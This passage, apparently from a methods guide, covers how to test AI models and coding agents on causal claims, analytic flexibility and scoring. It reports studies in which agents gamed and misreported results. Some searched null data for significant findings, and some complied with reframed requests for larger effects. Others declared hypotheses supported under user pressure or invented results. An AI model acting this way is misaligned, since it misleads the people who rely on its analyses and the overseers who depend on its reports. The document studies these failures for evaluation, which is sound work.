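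A prompt that asked for caution reduced the average rate of causal language to 5.0%, and the rate fell in every model except GPT-4.1. Most of these models can therefore correct their sources when told to. But all the articles were meant to be cross-sectional, so the result doesn't show whether the same prompt would make a model describe a trial's proven benefit as a mere association.

An examiner should base the main score on ordinary requests and report results separately for prompts that ask for caution about causal language, because users who know to ask for that caution probably need it least.

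### What 4,900 summaries measured

An older and widely cited result is about a broader problem. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models. They counted a conclusion as generalized if it did any of three things:

- described a whole category of people without saying how many ("parental warmth is protective")
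- used the present tense for a result
- recommended an action

A summary overgeneralized if it had a conclusion of this kind and the original text didn't. The table shows how often this happened when models summarized 100 medical abstracts under three prompts. The first only asked for a summary, the second told the model to work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

| | Simple | Step by step | Accuracy |
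|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 58% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 51% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 26% | 8% |

The 73% figure understates how often LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized when it could. Twenty of the 100 abstracts already had a generalized conclusion, so the model could overgeneralize only the other 80. It did so for 73 of them, or 91%.

Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion across the models, though it worked as intended on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may have backfired, just as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one. They didn't test this explanation, and they tried only one wording. In the 2026 study, a request for caution reduced causal language in four of five newer models. "Don't be inaccurate" doesn't specify which mistake to avoid,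 and a general statement in the present tense may not seem inaccurate. Naming the mistake seems more promising, though differences in the models and the scoring could also explain why only one study found a benefit.

These figures include overgeneralizations that add no causal claim, so they aren't rates of causal overclaiming. In one of the study's examples, an abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated with" a lower incidence of some cancers. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated with", which the study counts as an overgeneralization even though both versions are on rung 1. In another example, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk", which the study scores the same way even though it moves the claim from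 rung 1 to rung 3.

One objection is that summaries have to leave things out. A reader who asks for three sentences doesn't want the dose, age range and length of follow-up, and people normally describe scientific findings in the present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that generalizations can be warranted and useful. They judged only whether each summary went further than the text, not whether the evidence supported the generalization.

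Experts have summarized the same kind of research without this problem, which weakens the objection. Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The specialists' summaries weren't significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalized conclusions, while the models' were. However, those specialists were writing for other experts, and a press office might have done worse. The need to shorten a text also doesn't justify every change. Replacing "is associated with lower" with "lowers" saves three words but turns an association into a causal claim.

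Peters and Chin-Yee describe the models' summaries as nearly five times as likely as the specialists' to contain broad generalizations. That figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, which is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities, as in the sleep survey. If 40% of the specialists' summaries had contained a broad generalization, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 76% of the models' summaries did, about twice the specialists' rate.

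All ten models are now old. Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to do worse than earlier ones, but ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception, and none of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. This mixed pattern is a poor basis for predicting how a late-2026 model would score. The five-model experiment by Isch and colleagues gives more recent evidence, but only on causal language.

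### Headlines about coincidences

Earlier researchers looked for causal illusions, which are beliefs in a causal connection that the evidence doesn't support. In 2024, Carro and colleagues gave three models 100 abstracts about absurd correlations and asked for news headlines. GPT-4o mini wrote causal headlines 35% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 34%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so least often, at a rate close to the 22% an earlier study found in press releases written by people. All three did worse when the prompt implied the connection was causal.

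These models are long out of date, and the task may have exaggerated the problem. One headline was "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power", which few readers would take seriously. The correlations were also so silly that a model could have recognized them as coincidences without considering the study design. A plausible finding, such as the one about evening walks, is a harder test.

Psychologists often study the same illusion with contingency judgments. For example, they might say that 80 of 100 patients recovered with a pill and 80 of 100 without it, then ask how well the pill works. A model that answers "quite well" has misread the numbers. This task is useful for checking whether a model compares the two groups at all, but it doesn't test how the model reports somebody else's conclusion.

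### Can a model judge how strong the evidence is?

To choose the right rung, a model has to judge the evidence behind a claim. In a June 2026 study, Tayebi Arasteh asked 22 open-weight models to rate the support for medical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. Six gave no usable ratings, mostly because they chose one grade almost every time or ignored the required format. The other 16 had a median accuracy of 22.2%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

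Tayebi Arasteh also trained a simple classifier on each model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads a claim. This classifier was right about 47% of the time. The signal it picked up was mostly about vocabulary, so the result doesn't show that the models represent how strong the evidence is but leave it out of their answers. A program that only counted words and fragments of words did better, scoring 78.9 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, compared with a median of 71.8 for the classifiers that used activations. The classifiers did no better than chance when they were trained on two systems for grading evidence and tested on a third.

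The models' poor ratings also count less against them because they were given too little information. About 96% of the graded claims came from single trials, and their grades depended on how each trial's risk of bias compared with that of other trials in the collection. The models saw only a sentence about the result, and a doctor couldn't have worked out the grade from that either. Nearly half of the test claims were graded "low", so always answering "low" would have scored 49%, more than the typical classifier. However, the classifiers' scores had a correlation of 0.34 with the correct grades, which is a better sign that they had found something. The models' stated ratings had almost no correlation with the grades.

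A fairer test would give the model the study's methods. The examiner could ask which rung the study supports, request an ordinary summary in a separate session, and compare the two answers. Suppose a model correctly answers that the sleep survey supports only an association, but its summary recommends walking for better sleep. The model can judge the evidence but doesn't apply that judgment when it writes, and a prompt asking for caution may be enough to fix that. If the model instead answers that the survey proves walking improves sleep, asking for more careful wording might hide the mistake without correcting the misunderstanding.

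## Testing whether conclusions hold under pressure and across repeated runs

A model may report a study carefully once but fail to do so the next time, or when the user has said what they hope to hear. An examiner who runs each test item once, in neutral wording, will miss both problems.

### One dataset, eight answers

Suppose an analyst wants to know from medical records whether a stomach drug raises the risk of a broken hip within five years. Even with a sound target trial, several choices remain. The analyst can keep or exclude people who had broken a bone before. They can count every fracture, or ignore the first six months in both groups because a drug is unlikely to weaken bones that quickly. They can also adjust for how many other medicines each patient was taking at the start, which is a rough sign of frailty but is missing from many records. These invented risk ratios show what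 might happen:

| | Count all fractures | Ignore the first six months |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust for age, sex and illnesses | 1.31 (1.10–1.56) | 1.22 (1.01–1.47) |
| The same, excluding earlier fractures | 1.24 (1.02–1.51) | 1.16 (0.94–1.43) |
| Adjust for other medicines too | 1.17 (0.98–1.40) | 1.09 (0.90–1.32) |
| The same, excluding earlier fractures | 1.10 (0.90–1.34) | 1.02 (0.82–1.27) |

An analyst could defend any of these estimates, but only three of the eight are statistically significant. If a paper reported only the 1.31, readers might not be able to find any error in it. Statisticians call this freedom to choose among defensible analyses "analytic flexibility" or "the garden of forking paths."

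Stating the estimand removes some of the variation between estimates. Excluding people with earlier fractures changes the population, and ignoring the first six months changes the time span, so those estimates answer slightly different questions. The choice about other medicines remains, and it is enough to move the estimate from 1.31 to 1.17, which is no longer significant.

### Thousands of runs on the same data

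*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) ran AI agents 4,946 times on three datasets. Each agent received a hypothesis and a fixed estimand, and chose the rest of the analysis itself. Another model audited the runs and rejected a third of them for faults such as made-up results. On one question, about TV news and political views, the estimates that passed the audit still ranged from negative to positive.

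The researchers also told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and strongly encouraged others to find support for it. The share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported differed between these two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The 66-point gap occurred with data from a randomized trial, so random assignment doesn't protect a result from selective analysis.

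The audit narrowed the gaps but did not close them. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four models that did the analyses, and it rejected 18% of its own, the lowest rate among the four. Sonnet's analyses may have been better, or it may have audited them more leniently.

Sometimes runs disagree because the question is ambiguous. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data on a stock market fund. When asked whether trading volume had changed, 90 agents measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year, while the other 60 counted shares and found a fall of about 5%. These answers can both be true because the share price rose. The question about the gap between buying and selling prices defined its measure precisely. All 150 agents found that the gap fell, and the middle half of their estimates spanned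 only 0.43 percentage points.

### Opposite beliefs, opposite findings

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether an agent's stated belief affects its findings. One of their four questions was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. They gave agents a short pro- or anti-immigration persona and told them all to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 analyses in ten rounds and picked one to report.

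Pro-immigration agents tended to find that immigration raises support for welfare, and anti-immigration agents tended to find the opposite. The average gap was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analyzed the same survey. Shuffling the immigration figures so that no real effect could remain shrank the agents' gap by more than half but didn't eliminate it.

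The logs show that the two groups got nearly identical results in the first round, then drifted apart as each agent used earlier results to decide what to try next. The gap widened again when the agents chose which analysis to report. In one case, two agents saw almost the same negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support, while the pro-immigration agent blamed differences between countries and added controls. The pro-immigration agent's objection was reasonable, and a grader would normally give credit for naming a confounder, but a fair analyst would have raised the objection whether the estimate was positive or negative.

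Checking the finished reports one at a time doesn't solve this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports, and it passed the two sides' reports at similar rates. In a sample of 40 reports, a majority of three human reviewers passed 31. Passing wasn't a strong endorsement, because the reviewers saw only summaries and the humans agreed with each other rather weakly.

### How unusual is the reported result?

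Miao and colleagues propose a number called the m-value to show how far a reported result lies from the others an analyst could have reached:

m-value = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

In the hip fracture table, 1.31 is the highest of eight estimates, so its m-value is 2 × 1/8 = 0.25. The estimate of 1.17, near the middle, has an m-value of 1. The m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis, whereas a p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no effect and the analysis were fixed.

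No result can look very rare among only eight analyses, so the researchers' method, the Agentic Bootstrap, collects thousands. It runs agents with opposing and neutral personas, logs every analysis they try and keeps those that pass review. For the immigration question, this produced 4,392 analyses for about $100. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so reading one analysis with its interval would have given little idea of how much the answer depended on the analyst's choices.

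The human researchers' results were more extreme than this distribution would predict. Of their statistically significant results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 17% of the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting. Another possible explanation is that about a fifth of the human analyses used methods the agents never tried.

The m-value also measures how unusual an analysis is, not whether it is wrong. Suppose 98 of 100 analyses of the useless drug ignore illness and get 0.47, while two adjust for it and get 1.0. If the reviewer misses the confounding, the two correct analyses get an m-value of 0.04 and look suspicious.

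### Replaying the agent

An agent can also search for an impressive result even when no one has stated a belief. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) asked four leading agents for a compelling finding from simulated data in which every effect was zero. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with 5% for a single test chosen in advance. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 54%, and GPT-6.1-Sol's rate was 88%.

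The simulated trial in the paper measured nine outcomes at two dates. Testing all 18 and reporting the best would give a significant result about 60% of the time if the outcomes were unrelated. A rate of 88% therefore suggests a wider search, perhaps through subgroups or different sets of controls.

Gunsilius and colleagues correct for this by restarting the agent on many random subsamples of the data. They check whether it picks the same analysis more often when that analysis happens to look good:

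corrected p-value = reported p-value × (how often the agent picks the analysis when it looks at least this good ÷ how often it picks the analysis overall)

Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.03. It picks the same analysis on 60% of the subsamples where that analysis gives a p-value of 0.03 or lower, and on 25% of the rest. If there were no effect, only 3% of datasets would give a p-value that low, so the agent would pick this analysis about 26% of the time. The corrected p-value is 0.03 × 0.60 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.07, which is no longer significant.

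In a test on real immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, but it was still 2.42 times as likely to pick its analysis again when the result was significant as when it wasn't. An agent's promise not to search for significant results is therefore weak evidence that it avoided doing so.

The correction needs many reruns and relies on the agent to describe its own analysis accurately. It also corrects only for the search. If an agent compares raw death rates whatever the data look like, the correction leaves the useless drug's p-value tiny and the conclusion wrong.

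### Estimate, claim and tone

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst who lacks the skill to find the truth from one who lets something other than the evidence shape the conclusion. Pressure from a user tests for the latter, and it can change three things. Suppose a neutral request about the stomach drug produces the estimate 1.17 (0.98–1.40) and the sentence "The drug may raise the risk, but these data are also compatible with no effect." A user who hopes to prove harm might get any of these instead:

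| What changed | Report under pressure |
|---|---|
| The estimate | "The risk ratio was 1.31 (1.10–1.56)," from a different analysis |
| The factual claim | "The risk ratio was 1.17, so the drug raises the risk." |
| Only the tone | "A worrying 17% increase, although no effect remains possible" |

A grader who compares only numbers will miss the last two. The grader can catch the changed claim by using the ladder for causal wording, but a change of tone may leave the report on the same rung.

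### What pressure does to coding agents

In February 2026, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues tested two coding agents on four published political science datasets with null or near-null results. According to Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and the agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling such requests scientific misconduct. When the request was framed in some other ways, they complied and searched systematically for specifications with larger effects. The estimates grew most where the research design left the most analytic choices open. An agent's refusal of a blunt request therefore doesn't prove that it will resist a subtler one.

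In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found that an agent can reach a different conclusion even when its estimates barely change. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the immigration question, with three kinds of prompt: a neutral one, one that stated an anti-immigration belief, and one that told the agent to favor results supporting the hypothesis.

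| Runs that declared the hypothesis supported | Neutral | Stated belief | Told to favor support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's rate of support for the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90% when it was told to favor support. The share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicted, rose only from 19% to 26%, a difference that chance could explain.

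Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, such as four significant results out of six. Only eight plans did so when Claude Code was told to favor support. But Claude Code still declared the hypothesis supported in at least six of those eight runs, so asking for a rule isn't enough. The examiner should apply the rule to the estimates independently and compare the result with the agent's verdict.

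The stated belief had little effect in Alizadeh and colleagues' study, but in Miao and colleagues' study it produced opposite findings on the same question. The two studies used different models, and Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none. Alizadeh and colleagues also averaged all the estimates from each run, whereas Miao and colleagues looked at the one estimate the agent chose to report after ten rounds of searching. A test should give the agent room to search and should record both the average estimate and the one the agent reports.

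Averaging over different kinds of items can also hide a drop in accuracy on one kind. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), prompts that pushed for confirmation left overall accuracy stable for Claude Code and raised it for Codex. But on tasks where the right answer was that the data or code was unavailable, accuracy fell from 100% to 70% for Claude Code and from 90% to 60% for Codex. Tests that apply pressure therefore need to score unanswerable items separately.

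### Pressure to find fault

Balani and Panda also tested pressure in the opposite direction. They gave a model summaries of four invented results and asked for a neutral reading, a search for positive signs or a search for flaws. Another model judged whether the factual claim had changed and whether the tone had. There were 30 responses for each combination:

| Share with a changed claim / changed tone | Neutral | Search for positive signs | Search for flaws |
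|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% / 0% | 3% / 47% | 97% / 100% |
| Confounded result | 0% / 7% | 0% / 13% | 0% / 83% |
| No effect, larger study | 0% / 0% | 0% / 90% | 7% / 100% |
| Study too small to tell | 3% / 3% | 100% / 97% | 70% / 100% |

Asking for harsh criticism made the model doubt a real effect almost every time. Sceptical reviewers apply this kind of pressure, and an examiner who tests only for exaggerated benefits would miss this error.

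The 100% in the bottom row is less alarming than it looks, because most of those responses treated the small study as good evidence of no effect rather than claiming a positive one. The study couldn't settle the question either way. Balani and Panda say the factual errors are concentrated in two cells of their table, but the 70% beside the 100% is also high.

The summary of the confounded result already included a check that the apparent effect had failed, so the model didn't have to find the confounding itself. The zeros for that result therefore don't show that models hold firm when data are confounded. Each row also uses only one summary, and 30 responses to the same summary can't show how the model would treat other studies.

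### Running the test

An examiner can combine these ideas into one procedure:

1. State the estimand, so that differences between runs don't come from a vague question.
2. Write three versions of the request that differ in one sentence. One is neutral, one mentions a hope that there is an effect, and one mentions a hope that there isn't.
3. Run each version at least 20 times in fresh sessions, with the same data and tools.
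4. Record the estimate, the factual claim and the tone separately, along with every analysis the agent tried.
5. Report the spread among the neutral runs and the shift between the two hopes.

The hopes should be ordinary ones. For the stomach drug, the user could be a lawyer suing the manufacturer or a patient who wants to keep taking it. Invented results might look like this:

| | Hopes for harm | Neutral | Hopes for no harm |
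|---|---|---|---|
| Median risk ratio | 1.20 | 1.17 | 1.15 |
| Middle half of the estimates | 1.11–1.27 | 1.10–1.24 | 1.08–1.22 |
| Runs that conclude the drug raises the risk | 15 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

This model's estimates are fairly stable, differing by about 4% between the patient's hope and the lawyer's. But its conclusions differ by 60 percentage points, so the patient and the lawyer would usually get different answers.

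With 20 runs, a small shift is weak evidence of a real change. If a model declares support in half of them, its true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Claude Code's increase from two runs to five when a belief was stated could easily be chance.

The examiner should also include a version of the data with the treatment column shuffled. Any effect an agent finds there comes from chance or from its own choices. Shuffling also removes the confounding, so this version tests only for selective searching.

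### When every run agrees

A narrow spread across runs supports a conclusion only if the runs could have made different errors. If the hospital never recorded how ill its patients were, 20 runs could all give an estimated effect of 0.47 for the useless drug, whatever result the user said they hoped for, and the model would get a perfect score for stability.

Gao and Xiao found that agents can share strong habits. All 150 fitted a straight-line trend over time, and none used period-to-period changes, which are common among human researchers. On market efficiency, every Opus agent chose one type of measure, while 87% of the Sonnet agents chose another. An examiner who tested only Opus would have seen complete agreement and no sign that another measure was possible.

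Agents can also agree because they copy the same reports. Gao and Xiao showed each agent the five reports that AI reviewers had rated highest. Of the 87 Sonnet agents that had used the measure Sonnet agents chose most often, 62 switched to the one in those reports. For some measures, the spread of estimates then shrank by 80% to 99%, although the agents had no new data. If the top-rated reports had shared a mistake, it would probably have spread in the same way.

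Using models from several companies helps, but Bertran and colleagues warn that models may share blind spots from their training data. The examiner therefore needs some test items whose answers are known from a trial or a simulation, to check how often the runs agree on a wrong answer.

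## Combining the scores and deciding what they justify

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so an examiner has to decide which results matter for a particular use. That depends on how much each kind of mistake would harm the person relying on the model.

### Two models with the same average

In a hypothetical evaluation, two models analyze 200 datasets. The causal question is answerable from the data in 120 of them but not in the other 80, which lack an important variable. The examiner simulated the outcomes, so knows that the treatment works in half of each group. The models also summarize 100 published studies.

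| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Design has no fatal error | 90% | 80% |
| Estimate is close to the true effect | 90% | 45% |
| 95% interval contains the true effect | 70% | 55% |
| Summary is on the licensed rung | 45% | 90% |
| Declines an unanswerable question | 30% | 90% |
| Answers an answerable question | 95% | 60% |
| Average | 70% | 70% |

Model A handles the statistics well but overclaims, while Model B is cautious and often declines questions it could have answered. Their averages are identical, so they would appear equally trustworthy on a leaderboard that showed only the bottom row.

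The separate rows can mislead too. The first three cover the 120 answerable datasets, and the estimate and interval rows count a refusal as a failure. Model A therefore scores higher on the interval row, with 84 of 120 (70%) against Model B's 66 (55%). But 66 of the 72 intervals Model B gave (92%) contained the true effect, compared with 84 of Model A's 114 (74%). The examiner should report both percentages for each model, because the first measures how often the model is useful and the second measures how far to trust an interval it gives.

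The rows also don't show how often a model gets a whole analysis right. With scores of 90%, 90% and 70%, Model A could have a sound design, a close estimate and a good interval together in anywhere from 50% to 70% of its analyses, so the examiner should count those analyses directly.

### What a mistake costs

Suppose a doctor thinks a false causal claim does four times as much harm as a missed one, because patients would take a useless drug that has side effects. Let a missed effect cost 1 and a false claim cost 4. If the probability that the drug works is *p*, then:

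expected cost of saying it works = 4 × (1 − *p*)

expected cost of saying it doesn't = 1 × *p*

Making a causal claim has the lower expected cost when *p* is above 0.8, so the doctor wants a claim only above that probability. In general, the threshold is the cost of a false claim divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of missing a true one. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a fuller version in which correct answers can also have costs.

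The model can also answer "can't tell from the data", but this carries a loss too, because the doctor must wait or look elsewhere. If that loss is 0.4 whatever the truth is, the model should claim an effect only when the expected loss from doing so, 4 × (1 − *p*), is below 0.4, which requires *p* to be above 0.9. It should deny the effect when *p* is below 0.4 and abstain in between. Abstaining is worthwhile only if its loss is less than 0.8, the expected loss of either definite answer when *p* is 0.8.

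The model can follow this rule without a very precise probability, as long as its estimate is on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point about a similar rule.

### Which model each user should prefer

To apply the costs, the examiner sorts the 200 answers by whether the treatment really worked:

| | Model A | Model B |
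|---|---|---|
| Treatment works: claimed / denied / abstained | 80 / 5 / 15 | 36 / 4 / 60 |
| Treatment doesn't work: claimed / denied / abstained | 30 / 55 / 15 | 4 / 36 / 60 |

For the doctor, Model A's total penalty is 30 × 4 + 5 × 1 + 30 × 0.4 = 137. The next table repeats the calculation for two other users. One is a researcher choosing ideas to study further, for whom the two mistakes are equally bad. The other is a drug-safety team looking for side effects, for whom missing a real one is four times as bad as a false alarm. The penalty for abstaining is 0.4 for all three.

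| Total cost (lower is better) | Model A | Model B | Always "can't tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 137 | 68 | 80 |
| Researcher | 47 | 56 | 80 |
| Drug-safety team | 62 | 68 | 80 |

The doctor should choose Model B, and would do better with a program that always abstains than with Model A. The researcher should choose Model A. The safety team should narrowly prefer Model A, but would switch if the penalty for abstaining were less than a third of the penalty for a false alarm. With penalties of 1 for a missed effect and 0.4 for an abstention, Model B becomes the better choice once the penalty for a false claim exceeds about 1.35.

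These totals are comparable only between models tested on the same cases. Elkan shows why with a lending example that counts a lost profit as a payment. Correcting the accounting leaves the better choice for each customer unchanged but changes the totals for different groups of customers. A missed effect is also partly a lost benefit, so comparing a total of 68 on this test with a total of 50 on another is not very informative.

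A doctor may do the same thing after "it doesn't work" and "can't tell", namely not prescribe the drug. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain a measure that suits this case, called net benefit:

net benefit = (true claims − false claims × odds at the threshold) ÷ number of cases

At a threshold of 0.8 the odds are 4, so Model B scores (36 − 4 × 4) ÷ 200 = 0.10. This is the same score as ten true claims and no false ones per 100 questions. Model A scores −0.20, which is worse than ignoring it. A decision curve plots the score over a range of thresholds, so readers can look it up at the threshold that fits their priorities.

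### Telling the model the rule may not be enough

An examiner could state the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes for tests in general. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and an abstention earns nothing, a model should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds 0.8.

However, a high abstention rate does not show that a model is applying the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave factual questions to 12 versions of small open models. With a stated threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The wording affected abstention far more than the threshold did, though larger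 models may follow the threshold more closely.

The examiner can instead ask for a probability and apply the threshold afterward. This works only if the probabilities are accurate on the kind of question being asked. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate component to decide which of a model's answers to release. On one set of trivia questions, the component released more answers than a simpler filter (31% against 20%), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5% against 23%). On a second set, it scored below a system that always abstains. Because its performance differed this much between two sets of trivia questions, an examiner shouldn't assume that probabilities that are accurate on trivia will also be accurate on drug effects.

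### Scoring probabilities and intervals

A scoring rule for probabilities is proper if a model can't expect to gain by stating a probability other than the one it holds. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace to a 1950 paper on weather forecasts:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the effect is real and 0 if it isn't

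Lower scores are better. Suppose a model's honest probability is 0.7. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while exaggerating to 0.95 gives about 0.27. If the errors were not squared, exaggerating would improve the expected score, from 0.42 for reporting 0.7 to 0.30 for reporting a probability of 1.

Waghmare and Ziegel warn that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. The examiner should therefore choose the rule before seeing the results.

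For estimates, the examiner can use the interval score from CausalDS without scaling it by the size of the effect. The score for a 95% interval is its width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value, and lower is better. Suppose a drug truly cuts the risk of death by 4 percentage points. An interval from 4.5 to 6.5 is 2 points wide and misses by 0.5, so it scores 2 + 20 = 22. An interval from −1 to 9 does better, with a score of 10, although it is too wide for a doctor to tell whether the drug helps. An interval from 3 to 6 scores 3.

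Statisticians designed this score for predictions, where the interval is fixed and the outcome is still uncertain. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) notes that for a confidence interval, the true value is fixed and the interval is uncertain. A model could therefore do well by pulling every interval toward zero if most of the true effects in the test are small. The score also needs an exact true value, so it suits simulated data better than trials, whose results are uncertain.

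### How many cases the test needs

Suppose one model truly gets 70% of cases right and another gets 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the examiner needs about this many independent cases per model:

7.85 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.15² = 118

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. A slightly more exact formula gives 121 pairs. The *BMJ* review by Wang and colleagues, the largest collection of trials and their emulations, has only 106. If the examiner used just the 62 close emulations, the chance of detecting the difference would fall to about 53%.

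Giving both models the same cases helps, because hard cases then pull down both scores and much of the luck cancels out. The number needed depends on how often exactly one of the two models is right:

cases needed = 7.85 × (share of cases where only one model is right − 0.15²) ÷ 0.15²

If that share is 25%, about 80 cases are enough. With these two accuracies, the share can't be below 15%, which would require about 45 cases. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, the share is 36%, and the examiner again needs 118 cases.

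A small pilot is an unreliable basis for choosing the share. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, a study of diagnosis in an emergency intensive care unit, planned for at least 156 cases after a pilot with 30. The calculation used a gap of 18 percentage points between two models. But in the pilot, only the first model was right in seven cases and only the second in four, a gap of 10 points. Detecting that gap would take about 440 cases by the same kind of calculation. Both case counts include a correction for comparing four models, which raises the number needed.

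Running each case several times reduces the noise from a model's varying answers, though ten runs on one dataset still count as only one case. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) gives an example from a test of 164 coding questions. A difference between two models had to reach 11 points to be significant when the analysis didn't account for both models answering the same questions, and 8 points when it did. Averaging repeated answers as well lowered the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

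Related cases are a less obvious problem. If a model misunderstands how one insurance database records deaths, it may get every case from that database wrong. The usual correction is:

effective number of cases = number of cases ÷ (1 + (cases per group − 1) × correlation within a group)

With 120 cases in 12 groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the effective number of cases is 120 ÷ 2.8, or about 43. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for such groups tripled the margin of error on one reading test that asks many questions about each passage.

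The *BMJ* review's 106 pairs come from only 49 studies, and 43 of the pairs are in cardiology. Wang and colleagues dealt with this partly by repeating their analyses with one pair per study. An examiner could do the same but would lose over half the cases. It is better to draw a new test's cases from many databases and drug classes from the start.

### What to compare the models with

A score of 85% is impressive only if simpler methods can't match it, so the examiner should test at least three of them on the same cases.

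One baseline is to give the same sceptical answer, such as "can't tell", every time. This ignores the data, so a model that does no better for a particular user, as with Model A and the doctor, has no value to that user.

Another comparator is a simple standard analysis. An epidemiologist writes one script in advance that adjusts for every characteristic recorded before treatment, and runs it unchanged on every dataset. A model that does no better than the script may still be useful for explaining results, but not for its choice of analysis. In *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, the Netflix team used a stronger comparator, 44 methods from a 2016 causal inference competition, many of them tuned by hand, and found its agent competitive.

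The last comparator is a group of epidemiologists with the same files, protocol, software and time limit as the model. The limit needs to be realistic for people. If an agent finishes in 20 minutes, a 20-minute limit would mainly test how fast people work, so the examiner could allow everyone two working days per case and report the time they actually used. Completing 120 cases would then take up to 240 working days. Using a random subset of cases would take less time but make the human score less certain. Several people should take part, because one person's score may not represent epidemiologists in general.

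### What the report has to disclose

Developers often leave out the details that outsiders need to judge a test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports on chemical and biological risks against a published standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but they did so inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of them. A report on causal conclusions should include:

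- The exact model version, prompts, tools, time limit and number of attempts. The Netflix team gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same analysis plan with and without its tool, and the estimate with the tool was only a quarter as large.
- The source of every case, the number of separate databases, drug classes and studies, and any cases the examiner dropped.
- The answer key for each case (a trial, an expert analysis or a simulation) and how uncertain it is.
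- The costs, pass marks and main comparison, with evidence that the examiner fixed them before running the models.
- Every score separately, with its margin of error and the number of abstentions behind it.
- The people or models that graded the answers, and how often they agreed. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), ignoring the choice of grading model and prompt made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications.
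- The checks for recall, and which cases were public before the model's training ended.
- The comparators' scores. For human experts, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the standard used in that check, also asks for their number, qualifications, recruitment and resources, and any differences from the model's conditions.

The examiner should publish some complete cases, including failures, but keep the rest private so that the test stays usable.

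### What a pass would justify

Suppose the doctor decides that Model B has passed because 36 of its 40 causal claims (90%) were true, and the doctor needs 80%. Only 80 of Model A's 110 claims (73%) were true. These scores come from a test in which treatments worked in half of the cases, and that share may be different in the doctor's real questions.

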